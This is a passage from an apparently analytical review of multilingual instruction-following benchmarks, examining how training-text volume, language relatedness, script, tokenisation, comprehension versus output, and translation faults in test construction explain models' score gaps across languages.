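There are reasons to give this result less weight. The models have at most 7.5 billion parameters and predate those in the instruction-following studies. The correlations with training text cover only the 30 to 45 languages the models trained on, and XGLM's developers had increased the share of text in the smaller languages. Pokharel and colleagues also appear to have used plain percentages instead of logarithms, which can make a strong relationship look weak.

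### A worked example with fourteen languages

Burkert and colleagues' table of Common Crawl shares includes 14 of the languages in Marco-Bench-MIF, but not Russian, Swahili, Kazakh or Yoruba. The scores below are Zeng and colleagues' averages over their 25 models.

| Language | Share of pages | Rank by share | Average score | Rank by score | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.06% | 1 | 76.2 | 1 | 0 |
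| German | 5.98% | 2 | 70.7 | 5 | 3 |
| Japanese | 5.72% | 3 | 62.3 | 9 | 6 |
| Chinese | 4.99% | 4 | 65.8 | 7 | 3 |
| Spanish | 4.66% | 5 | 72.3 | 2 | 3 |
| French | 4.61% | 6 | 71.8 | 3 | 3 |
| Portuguese | 2.53% | 7 | 70.8 | 4 | 3 |
| Polish | 2.04% | 8 | 58.6 | 11 | 3 |
| Czech | 1.15% | 9 | 64.0 | 8 | 1 |
| Indonesian | 1.10% | 10 | 65.9 | 6 | 4 |
| Korean | 0.84% | 11 | 58.4 | 12 | 1 |
| Arabic | 0.65% | 12 | 62.1 | 10 | 2 |
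| Thai | 0.37% | 13 | 57.9 | 13 | 0 |
| Nepali | 0.053% | 14 | 50.0 | 14 | 0 |

To get Spearman's coefficient, square the differences in rank and add them up, which gives 112. Multiply by 6, divide by n(n² − 1), where n is the number of languages, and subtract the result from 1:

1 − (6 × 112) / (14 × 195) = 0.75

Scores correlate more strongly with the logarithm of a language's share of the text (Pearson's r = 0.86, the same as for translation) than with the share itself (r = 0.57). On a fitted straight line, scores rise by about 9 points for each tenfold increase in text.

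With only 14 languages, the rank correlation of 0.75 is imprecise. Its rough 95% interval runs from 0.35 to 0.92, so the data support a positive link but can't show whether it is moderate or very strong. The coefficient drops to 0.49 without English, Thai and Nepali, which are at the extremes, so text volume is a fairly poor guide to scores among languages with between 0.65% and 6% of pages. Adding Yoruba to the full set would raise the coefficient to 0.80, because Yoruba would almost certainly rank last in both text volume and score. A study can therefore get a higher coefficient just by including more languages with very little text.

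Averaging over 25 models also hides differences between them. For GPT-4o, r is 0.56 across 13 of these languages (all but Chinese), and a tenfold increase in text is associated with a score about 3 points higher, instead of 9. Leaving out Polish alone would raise r to 0.76.

MaXIFE shows a similar pattern. Eleven of its languages have a Common Crawl share in the same table, if we use Tagalog's share for Filipino, the national language based on it. Average scores and shares have a Spearman correlation of 0.57 across the eleven, or 0.73 without Filipino. Filipino averages 78.1%, just below English at 79.7%, although Tagalog accounts for only 0.010% of Common Crawl pages.

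### What the rival explanations predict

A single unusual language can shift these coefficients a lot, so it matters why a language is unusual. The possible explanations predict different patterns.

| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Related languages | A small language scores well if it has a close, well-supplied relative |
| Script | Languages in the same script score alike, and scripts that a model handles inefficiently score low |
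| Developers' choice of languages | The order of languages changes from one developer's models to another's |
| Text quality | A language with little text, but carefully written text, beats its volume in most models |
| A fault in one language's test | Most models score unusually low or high in that language, on that test only |

The most useful check is whether an exception appears in one developer's models or in nearly everyone's.

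### Exceptions in one developer's models

Cohere's Aya Expanse 32B met every constraint in 70.4% of the Hindi prompts in *IndicIFEval*, but in only 32.7% of the Marathi and 33.0% of the Gujarati ones (loose scores). The test is unlikely to be the cause of this gap, because Gemma 3 12B, a smaller model from Google, scored 81.9% in Hindi, 77.3% in Marathi and 77.0% in Gujarati on the same prompts.

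Cohere optimised Aya Expanse for 23 high- and mid-resource languages, while Gemma 3 12B supports more than 140, according to *Hearing to Translate* (2025). Those 23 include Hindi but none of the other 13 Indic languages in the benchmark.

Marco-Bench-MIF shows the same divide. Aya Expanse 32B scores between 62% and 75% in the 21 languages on Cohere's list, and between 19% and 65% in the other nine. Text volume could still explain part of this divide, because Cohere chose languages with a fair amount of text, and most models do badly in Yoruba and Kazakh.

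Hebrew and Hungarian make a cleaner comparison. Cohere's list includes Hebrew but not Hungarian.

| Model | Hebrew | Hungarian |
|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 70.8 | 53.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 73.8 |
| GPT-4o | 80.9 | 78.6 |

Cohere's Aya scores 17 points higher than Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B in Hebrew but 22 points lower in Hungarian. Both developers could draw on the same web, and both models answered the same prompts. Text volume, text quality and a faulty test should all affect the two models' scores in the same direction, so they can't explain the reversal. Most of it must come from something Cohere and Alibaba did differently. They might have differed in how they selected training text, in their later training or in how their models split up Hebrew words, but the scores don't show which.

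Llama 3.3 70B has stranger results, scoring 79.0% in Bengali but 54.7% in Ukrainian. The Bengali result holds up in *IndicIFEval*, where the model met every constraint in 77.0% of the Bengali prompts. The Ukrainian prompts seem sound, because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both score 78% on them. Llama scores higher in the related languages Russian (72.2%) and Czech (75.7%), but its ability in these languages did little to raise its Ukrainian score. It also scores oddly low in Arabic (61.9%) and Korean (62.5%), both well below its 73.3% in Swahili.

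Earlier versions suggest that Meta's training choices matter here. Zeng and colleagues tested three 70-billion-parameter Llama models, all from 2024.

| Model | Bengali | Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 33.3 | 43.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.9 | 38.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.0 | 54.7 |

Scores rose by 46 points in Bengali and 11 in Ukrainian. The amount of Bengali on the web can't have changed nearly enough in a year to explain that. Answers in the wrong language may be part of the problem in Ukrainian. When a prompt named the language of the reply, Llama 3.3 70B used it 82.4% of the time, compared with 90.7% for Mistral Large and 95.4% for GPT-4o. But these figures cover all 30 languages together, so the link to Ukrainian is a guess.

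### Exceptions that point to the test

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both score lower in Polish than in Swahili. Comparing Polish with Czech helps explain why, because Czech is also a Slavic language and uses the same script with different accents, but has about half as much text in Common Crawl as Polish.

| Model | Polish | Czech | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
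| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 79.7 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5 | 77.0 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.7 | 75.7 | 73.3 |
| Mistral Large | 68.7 | 77.3 | 54.6 |
| Qwen-Plus | 73.5 | 84.2 | 60.1 |

All six models, from five developers, score 6 to 11 points lower in Polish than in Czech. It is unlikely that all five developers neglected Polish in the same way. Complicated word endings, which could make it harder to use an exact keyword, probably don't explain the gap either, because Czech has them too. The most likely cause is a fault in the Polish prompts or in the programs that check the answers, though nobody has confirmed this by inspecting them.

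Even if the Polish scores are about 7 points too low, part of the exception remains, because Claude and GPT-4o would then do about as well in Polish as in Swahili, which has far less text. Mistral Large and Qwen-Plus score much lower in Swahili than in Polish even without the correction. Text volume therefore seems to matter less for some strong models than for others, at least in languages with more text than Yoruba.

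In MaXIFE, three of the five models score higher in Swedish than in English. GPT-4o scores 89.6% in Swedish and 86.2% in English, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro score 2 to 3 points higher in Swedish. Liu and colleagues suggest that Swedish benefits from the large amount of English training text because the languages are related. That could explain why Swedish scores are close to English scores, but not why they are higher. Liu and colleagues list the result as an open question.

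The same three models also score higher in Romanian and Filipino than in English. GPT-4o scores 1 point higher in Romanian than in English on MaXIFE, but 8 points lower on Marco-Bench-MIF. Since the model is the same, the advantage over English probably comes from MaXIFE. Its English prompts may be slightly harder to satisfy, or its checks may be slightly more lenient in some other languages. Swedish can't be compared this way because Marco-Bench-MIF doesn't include it.

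Hindi may be another case of a test problem. All four of the 2024 models that Liu and colleagues tested score lower in Hindi than in either Bengali or Kyrgyz, which has only about 5 million speakers and 0.013% of Common Crawl pages. In *IndicIFEval*, however, Hindi has the highest average of the 14 Indic languages, 6 points above Bengali. The two studies tested different models, so this is weaker evidence than the Romanian comparison.

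### How much do relatives and script help?

Asturian, a small language of northern Spain, offers some of the best evidence that related languages help. Neither Asturian nor Croatian was a listed training language for XGLM or BLOOMZ. On the topic-sorting test, Pokharel and colleagues report a score of 0.52 for Asturian, close to the 0.56 for Spanish, and only 0.32 for Croatian. Far more text exists in Croatian than in Asturian, but neither model was trained on a language as close to Croatian as Spanish is to Asturian.

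Malay seems to benefit in the same way. It isn't on Cohere's list, but it is very similar to Indonesian, which is. Aya Expanse 32B scores 64.8% in Malay and 67.5% in Indonesian, compared with 56% or less in the other eight unlisted languages of Marco-Bench-MIF.

A more distantly related language helps much less. Aya scores only about 33% in Marathi and Gujarati, even though they belong to the same branch of Indo-European as Hindi. Aya's other scores in *IndicIFEval* show that sharing a script doesn't make up the difference.

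| Language | Script | Aya Expanse 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Devanagari | 70.4 |
| Urdu | Perso-Arabic | 57.6 |
| Nepali | Devanagari | 37.7 |
| Marathi | Devanagari | 32.7 |
| Sanskrit | Devanagari | 29.9 |

Urdu does far better than the three languages that use Hindi's script but are less closely related to Hindi. It is written in a different script but shares most of its grammar and everyday vocabulary with Hindi. It may also benefit from Arabic and Persian, both on Cohere's list, because it has borrowed many words from them.

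A correlation between models' scores in two related languages does not by itself show that skills transfer within the family, because a model that is good in one language tends to be good in most. Zeng and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between scores in Turkish and Kazakh, both Turkic languages, and take it as a sign of such transfer. But scores in Kazakh and Swahili, which are unrelated, correlate at 0.96 across the 21 of their models with scores in both.

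Liu and colleagues observe that Indo-European languages generally do better in MaXIFE. Yet the Austronesian languages Filipino, Indonesian and Malay average 77% to 78%, while the Indo-European languages Hindi, Bengali and Armenian average about 68%. Many Indo-European languages also have a lot of text, which makes it hard to separate the effect of language family from that of the amount of text. *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* (2025) reports this problem in a study of word meanings. Similarity in sentence structure was highly correlated with the amount of training text. Both predicted how well a skill carried over to a new language, but similarity did so less strongly and less consistently.

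Languages written in the Latin script don't always score well either. Zulu, Malagasy and Quechua all use it, and their MaXIFE averages of 47% to 63% are below the 66% to 68% of Kyrgyz, Armenian and Georgian, which use other scripts.

Script could still affect scores through the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Burkert and colleagues found that Google's tokeniser uses up to 3.4 times as many tokens per character for Tigrinya as for English. For Tigrinya and Khmer, Mistral's and NVIDIA's tokenisers use 10 to 13 times as many. Michail and colleagues found that accuracy was lower in languages whose words split into more pieces. This doesn't prove that splitting causes the errors, because developers build tokenisers from samples of text, and languages that are rare in the sample tend to split into more pieces.

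### Text quality and grammar

Maltese is the clearest case in which the quality of text may make up for its quantity. It accounts for only 0.003% of Common Crawl pages but scores about 0.74 on Burkert and colleagues' translation test, where a straight line from Fijian to German would put it near 0.47. Burkert and colleagues suggest that the higher score comes from carefully prepared translations and long-term institutional support, since Maltese is an official language of the European Union. But paired translations are especially useful for learning to translate, so Maltese may have less of an advantage in following instructions.

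A language's grammatical complexity may also affect scores. Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025, *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*) asked six models to form the plurals of invented nouns in English, Spanish, Catalan and Greek. The models were more accurate in English and Spanish, and the researchers conclude that the size of the speaker community matters more than grammatical complexity.

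The study can barely separate the effect of grammar from the effect of the amount of training text. English and Spanish have the most speakers of the four languages and, by the study's measure, the simplest grammars, so the two explanations differ only in whether they predict that Greek or Catalan should come last. The study also uses speaker numbers as a stand-in for training text, although it notes that Catalan has a strong online presence for its size.

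## Does the model fail to understand the instruction or to write the answer?

Models fail at both, and which causes more of the failures depends on the language and the model. Weaker models lose many points by misreading prompts in low-resource languages, and they recover more than half of that loss when given the same request in English. Writing the answer is a separate difficulty, even in high-resource languages such as Spanish and Chinese. For the strongest current models in languages like Yoruba, it is still unknown which problem is larger, because nobody appears to have run the experiment that would settle it.

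### Four steps where scarce text can hurt

One MaXIFE prompt is a request in Zulu for a song protesting a teacher's unreasonable behaviour. The song must have 60 to 80 words, begin and end with the same sentence, and start every paragraph with three asterisks. A model can go wrong at four steps in responding to this prompt.

The tokeniser usually splits a prompt in a low-resource language into more tokens than the same request in English, and the model has seen each sequence of tokens less often in training. Word limits also become harder to follow, because the model generates tokens and has to track which ones form a word.

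Second, the model has to work out what the request means. If its training text included little Zulu, it might recognize the words for "song" and "teacher" but miss the phrase for "the same as".

Third, it has to keep track of all three conditions until the last sentence. Little research isolates this step. The closest evidence comes from *IndicIFEval*, which tested Qwen3 models with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Thinking raised accuracy by about 5 to 8 points and narrowed the gap between English and Indic languages at almost every model size. The models may lose track of constraints when they answer directly, or they may use the reasoning to translate the prompt into English, which would help with the second step.

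Fourth, the model has to write correct Zulu, and it has to write in Zulu at all.

A failed answer often looks the same whether the model misunderstood the instruction or understood it but couldn't write the answer. To find out which happened, researchers either look at the model's intermediate results or change the language of one part of the task at a time.

### English-centred processing inside the model

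A language model represents text as numbers and adjusts them through a series of layers. Researchers use a technique called the logit lens to convert the numbers at an intermediate layer into words, as if that layer were the last one. This gives a rough view of what the model would have answered at that point.

*The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (Bafna, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the logit lens to decode words from the intermediate layers of two 8-billion-parameter models, Aya 23 and Llama 3.1, as they translated 400 single words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages. The middle layers often produced the right word in the wrong language. For about 92% of the correct final answers, a correct translation into some other language had appeared at an earlier layer. English made up 31% of the correct intermediate words in Aya and 49% in Llama, and most of the others were in high-resource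 languages.

The switch to the requested language happened in roughly the last four layers and usually worked for French and Indonesian. For Marathi, the correct word in another language often disappeared without a correct Marathi word replacing it.

To measure how often this happens, Bafna and colleagues calculate the share of failures in which the model had the answer and lost it:

(words solved at some layer − words correct at the end) / words wrong at the end

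Suppose a model finds the right concept at some layer for 300 of the 400 words but gives the right Marathi word for only 100. Of its 300 failures, 200 happened after it had found the concept, a share of 67%. In the actual experiment, this share exceeded half for 65% of the language pairs in Aya and 78% in Llama, and it was especially high when the target language was low-resource. When the source language was low-resource, the models more often failed before finding the concept. Given a Telugu word, for example, Aya often had no correct answer in any language at any layer.

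So models mainly have trouble writing when the output language is low-resource and understanding when the input language is, and someone who talks to a model in Telugu runs into both problems. But the measure probably exaggerates the writing problem. A word counts as solved if any intermediate layer has it right in any language except the source, while the final answer has to match a list of accepted answers built with Google Translate, which may lack good synonyms in smaller languages. Translating single words is also very different from writing a song under three constraints. The task instruction was always in English.

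*LinguaMap* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt et al., 2026) found a similar sequence in Qwen3-32B. Prompts with the same meaning in different languages became more alike in the early layers, stayed alike in the middle ones and separated again near the end. The early and middle layers leaned towards English. Those of an older model, BLOOM 7.1B, did not, so English-centred processing depends on how developers train a model. When Tamo and colleagues retrained only the last layers, both models replied in the right language more than 98% of the time, which supports the idea that these layers control the choice of language. None of the six languages tested is low-resource by most definitions.

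### Asking in English for an answer in another language

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on instruction following. They gave two models MaXIFE's prompts in English and added a request to answer in the target language, such as "Your response should be in Zulu." The model then has to write Zulu without having to understand it. The table shows loose scores in percent, and the high-resource average excludes English.

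| Language of the answer | GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompt in that language | GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompt in English | Gemini 1.5 Flash, prompt in that language | Gemini 1.5 Flash, prompt in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 high-resource languages | 68.0 | 68.6 | 76.7 | 78.2 |
| 8 medium-resource languages | 58.7 | 67.0 | 72.3 | 77.9 |
| 8 low-resource languages | 31.5 | 52.7 | 65.8 | 74.6 |
| Kyrgyz | 29.3 | 59.1 | 74.9 | 78.5 |
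| Telugu | 33.0 | 55.6 | 68.8 | 73.5 |
| Malagasy | 29.7 | 55.9 | 64.7 | 79.8 |
| Zulu | 30.1 | 49.8 | 60.3 | 76.9 |
| Quechua | 29.5 | 43.6 | 48.4 | 66.5 |

With English prompts, GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap between high-resource and low-resource languages shrinks from 36 points to 16, and Gemini's shrinks from 11 points to less than 4. The language of the prompt appears to account for more than half of GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap and two-thirds of Gemini's.

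These shares are best treated as upper estimates, mainly because the score appears to cover only the original constraints and not the added request to answer in a particular language. A model that ignored the request and answered in English could therefore still score well. Gemini scored 79.8% in Malagasy, higher than its 78.1% for English prompts with English answers, which is hard to believe if all the answers were in Malagasy.

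An English prompt also removes any translation errors. If the Quechua prompt was unclear, a model that reads Quechua well may still score better with the English one.

Liu and colleagues tried the method on all five of their models with a small set of prompts, then ran the full experiment only on the two where it worked relatively well. The gains for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were presumably smaller, which would make sense for models that already understood most of the prompts.

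### Is tokenisation to blame?

The same experiment offers some evidence on the first step. Burkert and colleagues found that some non-Latin scripts need several times as many tokens as English. If splitting text into more tokens were the main reason models misread prompts, switching to English should help most in languages with those scripts.

Gemini 1.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern. English prompts added 15 to 18 points in Malagasy, Zulu and Quechua, which use the Latin script, but only 2 to 6 points in Kyrgyz, Armenian, Georgian, Tamil and Telugu. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained about equally in both groups, averaging 20 points in the Latin-script languages and 22 in the others.

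A shortage of text in the three Latin-script languages explains Gemini's pattern better than tokenisation does. The comparison is limited, though, because it covers only eight languages and Google's tokeniser handles at least some non-Latin scripts much more efficiently than some rivals do. Switching the prompt to English also doesn't change how heavily the answer is split into tokens, so the experiment doesn't show how much tokenisation hurts writing.

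Tamo and colleagues found that mixed-language prompts often hurt performance more in languages more distant from English. They suggest that shared word pieces may reduce the loss in closer languages, but these languages also share grammar and vocabulary with English, which could explain the difference too. A clean test would be to train two models on the same text with different tokenisers and compare how well they follow instructions.

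### Asking in an Indic language for an answer in English

*IndicIFEval* includes the reverse case, in which the model has to read Hindi but write English. Some of IFEval's constraints concern capital letters, which Indic scripts don't have. *IndicIFEval* keeps these prompts, but adds "Respond in English" to the start and translates the whole text. The model does well on this task.

Even so, accuracy was 28 points lower in Hindi than with the original English prompts, compared with a drop of 11 to 16 points for the other kinds of constraint. Averaged over the Indic languages, the Llama and Aya models lost more than 50 points on the capital-letter prompts, while Gemma lost 8.

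Poor Hindi writing can't explain a loss in English answers, but misunderstanding isn't the only other possible cause, because the translated task is also harder than the original. A model that gets an English prompt replies in English by default and only has to follow the rule about capitals. With a Hindi prompt, it must also override its default of replying in the user's language. When the researchers read the failed answers, they found that some models continued in the Indic language, while others switched to English but ignored the rule about capitals. The researchers don't report how common each failure was. Scoring the language and the capitals separately would have shown whether the models misread the rule or answered in the wrong language.

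The benchmark also has prompts that require an answer in some other language, such as German. On these, Gemma appears to have done 11 points better with Indic prompts than with English ones. This was because it often responded to English prompts by adding helpful translations or transliterations in brackets, which broke the rule that the answer use only one language.

### Do newer models show the same pattern?

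No one appears to have repeated the MaXIFE experiment with 2026 models in low-resource languages. The best recent evidence covers only English, Spanish and Chinese. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) independently varies the languages of the instruction, the text to work on and the answer, which are usually the same. For instance, a Spanish-speaking employee might ask in Spanish for a Chinese summary of an English email thread. The paper tests all 27 combinations on 20 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-Max. An answer counts as a success only if it has the right meaning, is in the right language and meets the explicit constraints.

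| Part of the task | English | Spanish | Chinese | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 74.4 | 75.5 | 73.7 | 1.8 |
| Text to work on | 72.9 | 75.8 | 75.0 | 2.9 |
| Answer | 81.9 | 71.1 | 70.6 | 11.3 |

Asking for answers in Spanish or Chinese instead of English lowered scores by about 11 points, while the language of the instruction hardly mattered. This fits MaXIFE's results for high-resource languages, where English prompts made little difference. Once a model understands a language well, most of the remaining loss comes from writing the answer in it.

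The loss came mainly from accuracy of meaning and use of the right language, which fell by 6 to 11 points. Models met the constraints almost as often in Spanish (87.3%) and Chinese (87.8%) as in English (88.7%). Some of the Spanish penalty reflects strict scoring, since a Spanish answer failed if it kept the word "Room" in "Room 327". When Zhan and colleagues allowed limited leftovers of this kind in a subset of the answers, the Spanish score rose from 55.0% to 63.7%, while the Chinese score barely changed.

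*Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) finds that failures to understand the question account for most of the gap between languages on reasoning tasks, especially for low-resource languages, and that writing the answer adds very little. Correcting the model's understanding of the question nearly eliminated the gap on both hard and easy problems.

The two findings are compatible. Reasoning problems usually end in a short answer, so there isn't much text to get wrong. Similarly, Zhan and colleagues found that Chinese answers did as well as English ones in a task where the answer was just a time, place or name. Most instruction-following prompts ask for a letter, a story or a song, so writing probably matters more for them than for reasoning tests, even in low-resource languages.

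### Answers in the wrong language

Language confusion is the tendency to reply in a language other than the one the user asked for. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) describes the usual test, the Language Confusion Benchmark, which covers 15 languages. In one half of the benchmark, the prompt is in the target language, and in the other, an English prompt names the language to answer in. A reply passes only if every line is in the right language.

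Zeng and colleagues measured the same ability using the IFEval prompts that require an answer in a particular language. The table shows these scores next to each model's average across all constraints in 30 languages.

| Model | Answers in the requested language | All constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 95.7 | 62.7 |
| GPT-4o | 95.4 | 80.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0 | 81.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91.8 | 62.8 |
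| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.4 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.0 | 55.5 |
| Aya 23 35B | 68.9 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3 | 37.9 |

Scores for answering in the right language range from 58% to 96%, and model size predicts them poorly. Gemma 2 9B, for example, beats Llama 3.3 70B by 9 points. Aya Expanse 32B scores highest but trails GPT-4o by 17 points on constraints overall, so choosing the right language is only a small part of following instructions.

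A response can also pass when its text is poor. One Chinese prompt asks for a joke in Swahili that includes the words for "Thursday" and "merge". GPT-4o told a coherent joke about Thursday and Friday, but it wrote in Chinese and failed. Aya Expanse 32B passed with garbled Swahili about merging "the misfortunes of Saturday and Thursday".

Answers in the wrong language can make a model seem less capable than it is. *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on English factual questions preceded by an irrelevant Hindi sentence. The model wrote 58% of its answers in Devanagari script, and automatic scoring marked most of them wrong. A review of 148 of the Devanagari answers, all to questions the model had answered correctly without the Hindi sentence, found that 120 were still correct in meaning. Correcting for this cut the measured error rate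 from 71% to 47%.

Tamo and colleagues found an even sharper split in Qwen3-32B. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, it replied in the intended language 45% of the time when the whole prompt was in that language. When the instructions were in English and only the question was in the other language, the rate fell to 8%, while accuracy rose from 52% to 61%. Not all of these replies were necessarily errors, since English is a natural response to English instructions. Language identification is also unreliable on very short answers. Still, the experiment shows that a model can understand a question and solve it but reply in the wrong language.

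Stronger models less often answer entirely in the wrong language, but they still make small slips. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) checked translations that should have contained no Latin letters and found stray characters in 0.35% of Claude Sonnet 4's answers, 0.67% of GPT-5-Chat's and 5.07% of Qwen3-235B's. Slips this rare can't account for gaps of 10 points or more. In very low-resource languages, models still write whole answers in the wrong language, as Mukherjee and colleagues found with longer texts in 2026.

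### What the different constraints reveal

*IndicIFEval* found that models followed format constraints such as bullet points and JSON best, and were much better at avoiding a given word than at including one. It concludes that the models understand which concept to leave out but struggle to produce the exact form of a required word. Part of the difference has a simpler explanation, which is that an answer that ignores the prompt will usually contain neither the forbidden word nor the required one, and so will pass only the test for avoiding a word.

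It is therefore useful to compare the constraints a model would meet by accident with those it would not. These are GPT-4o's scores from MaXIFE's detailed tables for four languages, of which only Swedish is high-resource.

| Constraint | Swedish | Zulu | Telugu | Quechua |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered list | 96.6 | 95.1 | 92.9 | 97.1 |
| Avoid a given word | 97.1 | 99.0 | 98.1 | 18.4 |
| Avoid emoji | 93.8 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 21.4 |
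| Start with a given word | 74.2 | 48.4 | 12.9 | 29.0 |
| Number of words within a range | 86.2 | 73.1 | 51.7 | 9.5 |
| No commas | 99.9 | 31.4 | 58.9 | 52.5 |
| Positive tone | 98.9 | 98.9 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Sarcastic tone | 99.3 | 49.0 | 54.9 | 0.0 |

The Quechua results look like a failure to understand the instruction. GPT-4o scored 18% on avoiding a word, so it must usually have used the word that the prompt ruled out. It may have mistaken the ban for a request, or repeated the prompt instead of answering it. Bad Quechua writing wouldn't have this effect. The prompts and the checking program were probably sound, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 100% on the same constraint. Much of Claude's large lead in Quechua therefore seems to come from understanding the prompts.

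The scores for tone fit this reading. Models give friendly answers by default, so an answer can meet a request for a positive tone even if the request has no effect on it. Models aren't sarcastic by default, and GPT-4o scored zero on sarcasm in Quechua and about half in Zulu and Telugu. Liu and colleagues' general finding that models still follow tone instructions well across languages is therefore too favourable for some tones. The AI judge may have missed some of the sarcasm, but programs can check for banned words and emoji without judging tone.

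Word counts suggest a different problem, since Claude probably understood that length mattered but wrote too few words. When it had to stay within a range of words, it scored 98.5% in Swedish, but 38.7% in Zulu, 13.7% in Quechua and 12.1% in Tamil. When prompts set only a maximum, it scored 100% in all three weaker languages. These languages put into one long word what English spreads over several, so a text of normal length contains fewer words. If a model judges length partly by tokens or by habits learned from English, it will tend to stop too early. This is the clearest sign in these results that the way a language builds and splits its words could directly affect whether a model meets a constraint, although nobody has tested the explanation.

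Starting with a given word is also hard because, as *IndicIFEval* points out, the word order of Indic languages can make such an opening unnatural or even ungrammatical. A model may therefore break the rule because it writes good Telugu.

Zeng and colleagues found that the top models' scores on punctuation instructions differed by less than 3 points between Arabic and Chinese, two higher-resource languages. But GPT-4o's score for avoiding commas fell from almost 100% in Swedish to 31% in Zulu, where Claude scored 44%. Formatting instructions could be hard too. When a title had to be in brackets, no model scored above 30% in Zulu. However, none scored above 22% in Turkish, where the same models do well on most constraints, so the test may be at fault.

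The open models that Ojewale and colleagues tested failed every Yoruba prompt about how an answer starts or ends, and the cause is still unclear. In their dataset, only the prompt's text differs from the English version, so the checking program may have looked for an English closing phrase when the prompt asked for a Yoruba one. That would explain some of the failures, but not those on prompts that ask for the whole answer in double quotation marks, which IFEval puts in the same group.

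MaXIFE has a similar quotation-mark constraint. All five models scored below 5% on it in Zulu and zero in Quechua, though GPT-4o and Claude scored 79% and 87% in Swedish. The models may not know the local term for quotation marks, or the translators may have chosen an unclear one. Researchers could test this by showing the marks themselves in the prompt and checking whether the scores improve.

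## How much of the gap comes from the way the test is made?

Faults in the test can explain most of the reported gap between English and a high-resource language such as French, but probably only a few points of the gap between English and Yoruba. Three models that fell 16 to 21 points from English to French on CL-IFEval lost less than 2 points on Marco-Bench-MIF. Zeng and colleagues compared machine-translated Yoruba prompts with corrected ones, and the correction closed about 2 points of a 36-point gap between Yoruba and four other languages. Most low-resource languages have no such comparison.

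### How translation breaks a constraint

Most multilingual tests start from IFEval's English prompts. The translation has to get the words right and also keep each constraint possible, about as hard as it was in English, and consistent with the program that checks it.

Rules about capital letters are the clearest example. The scripts of Hindi, Arabic, Chinese and Japanese don't have capitals, so no Hindi answer can be "in all capital letters", and every Hindi answer obeys a rule that allows at most five words in capitals.

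Translation errors in keyword tests are harder to notice. The checking program stores the required word separately from the prompt, and if software translates the two separately, the keyword can be translated differently in each. *IndicIFEval* gives the example of "cook", which a translation program rendered as "chef" when given the word alone. If the full prompt asks for the verb, a model that uses the verb as instructed will fail because the checking program searches for the noun.

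The same paper lists faults that turned up when software translated IFEval prompts into Hindi. The researchers caught these before testing any model.

| English prompt | Hindi translation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Write a haiku with the words "mom" and "mother" | Both keywords become the same word | One word meets two requirements |
| Translate a Chinese sentence into German without using "heute" (today) | The ban now applies to the Hindi word for "today" | Any German answer obeys the ban |
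| End with a set phrase and add nothing after its last word, "with" | The Hindi phrase doesn't contain the word for "with" | Part of the instruction makes no sense |
| Summarise a text in fewer than four sentences | Only the text is left | The model never sees the instruction |

The first two faults make the prompt easier, so bad translation can raise a score as well as lower it. The net effect on a language's score is hard to guess without measuring it.

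Some constraints stop working in another language even when every word is translated correctly. Beginning an answer with "Is" is easy in English but hard to match in Hindi, where the verb normally comes last. Japanese has no spaces between words, so there is no simple way to count them. Constraints on letters rarely work after translation either. In one example from Sant and colleagues, the answer must be a five-letter word that starts with "d" and ends with "s". The English answer is "dress", but its Spanish translation, "vestido", has seven letters, starts with "v" and ends with "o".

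To estimate how common such cases are, Sant and colleagues also had a language model, guided by fixed rules, sort 51,760 English training examples by whether translation would preserve the task. The model classified 54% as fully translatable and 25% as translatable except for some part, such as computer code, that had to stay as it was. It classified the other 21% as needing to be rebuilt in the new language, mostly because they involved grammar, spelling or counting letters. The share that needs rebuilding is probably higher in IFEval, which consists largely of rules about form.

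### Four ways to repair a test

Researchers have tried dropping the broken prompts, writing new ones for each language, adapting the translations, and building prompts from text originally written in the language. Each method makes the test fairer in some way, but most make its scores harder to compare with English scores.

| Test | Prompts per language | Same prompts in every language? |
|---|---|---|
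| CL-IFEval | 371 | Yes |
| M-IFEval | 115 to 235 | No |
| Marco-Bench-MIF | 541 | Partly, because names and topics change |
| *IndicIFEval*, translated prompts | 321 | Yes |
| *IndicIFEval*, prompts from native text | 257 to 457 | No, and there is no English version |

#### Dropping prompts

Ojewale and colleagues used the simplest method for CL-IFEval. They kept 371 of the 541 prompts and used the same ones in all six languages, so no language has more prompts of a difficult kind than another.

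It isn't clear why Ojewale and colleagues removed 170 prompts. The only reason they give is that some scripts lack capital letters. *M-IFEval* (Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues, 2025) counts 89 constraints on capital letters in the English original, so that reason can account for at most 89 of the missing prompts.

Dropping prompts also changes the gap. The capital-letter prompts that *IndicIFEval* kept produced its largest Hindi gap, so a test without them will tend to show a smaller one. Dropping prompts also only removes faults that somebody has noticed. For example, the Yoruba prompts that every model failed are still in CL-IFEval.

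#### Writing constraints for one language

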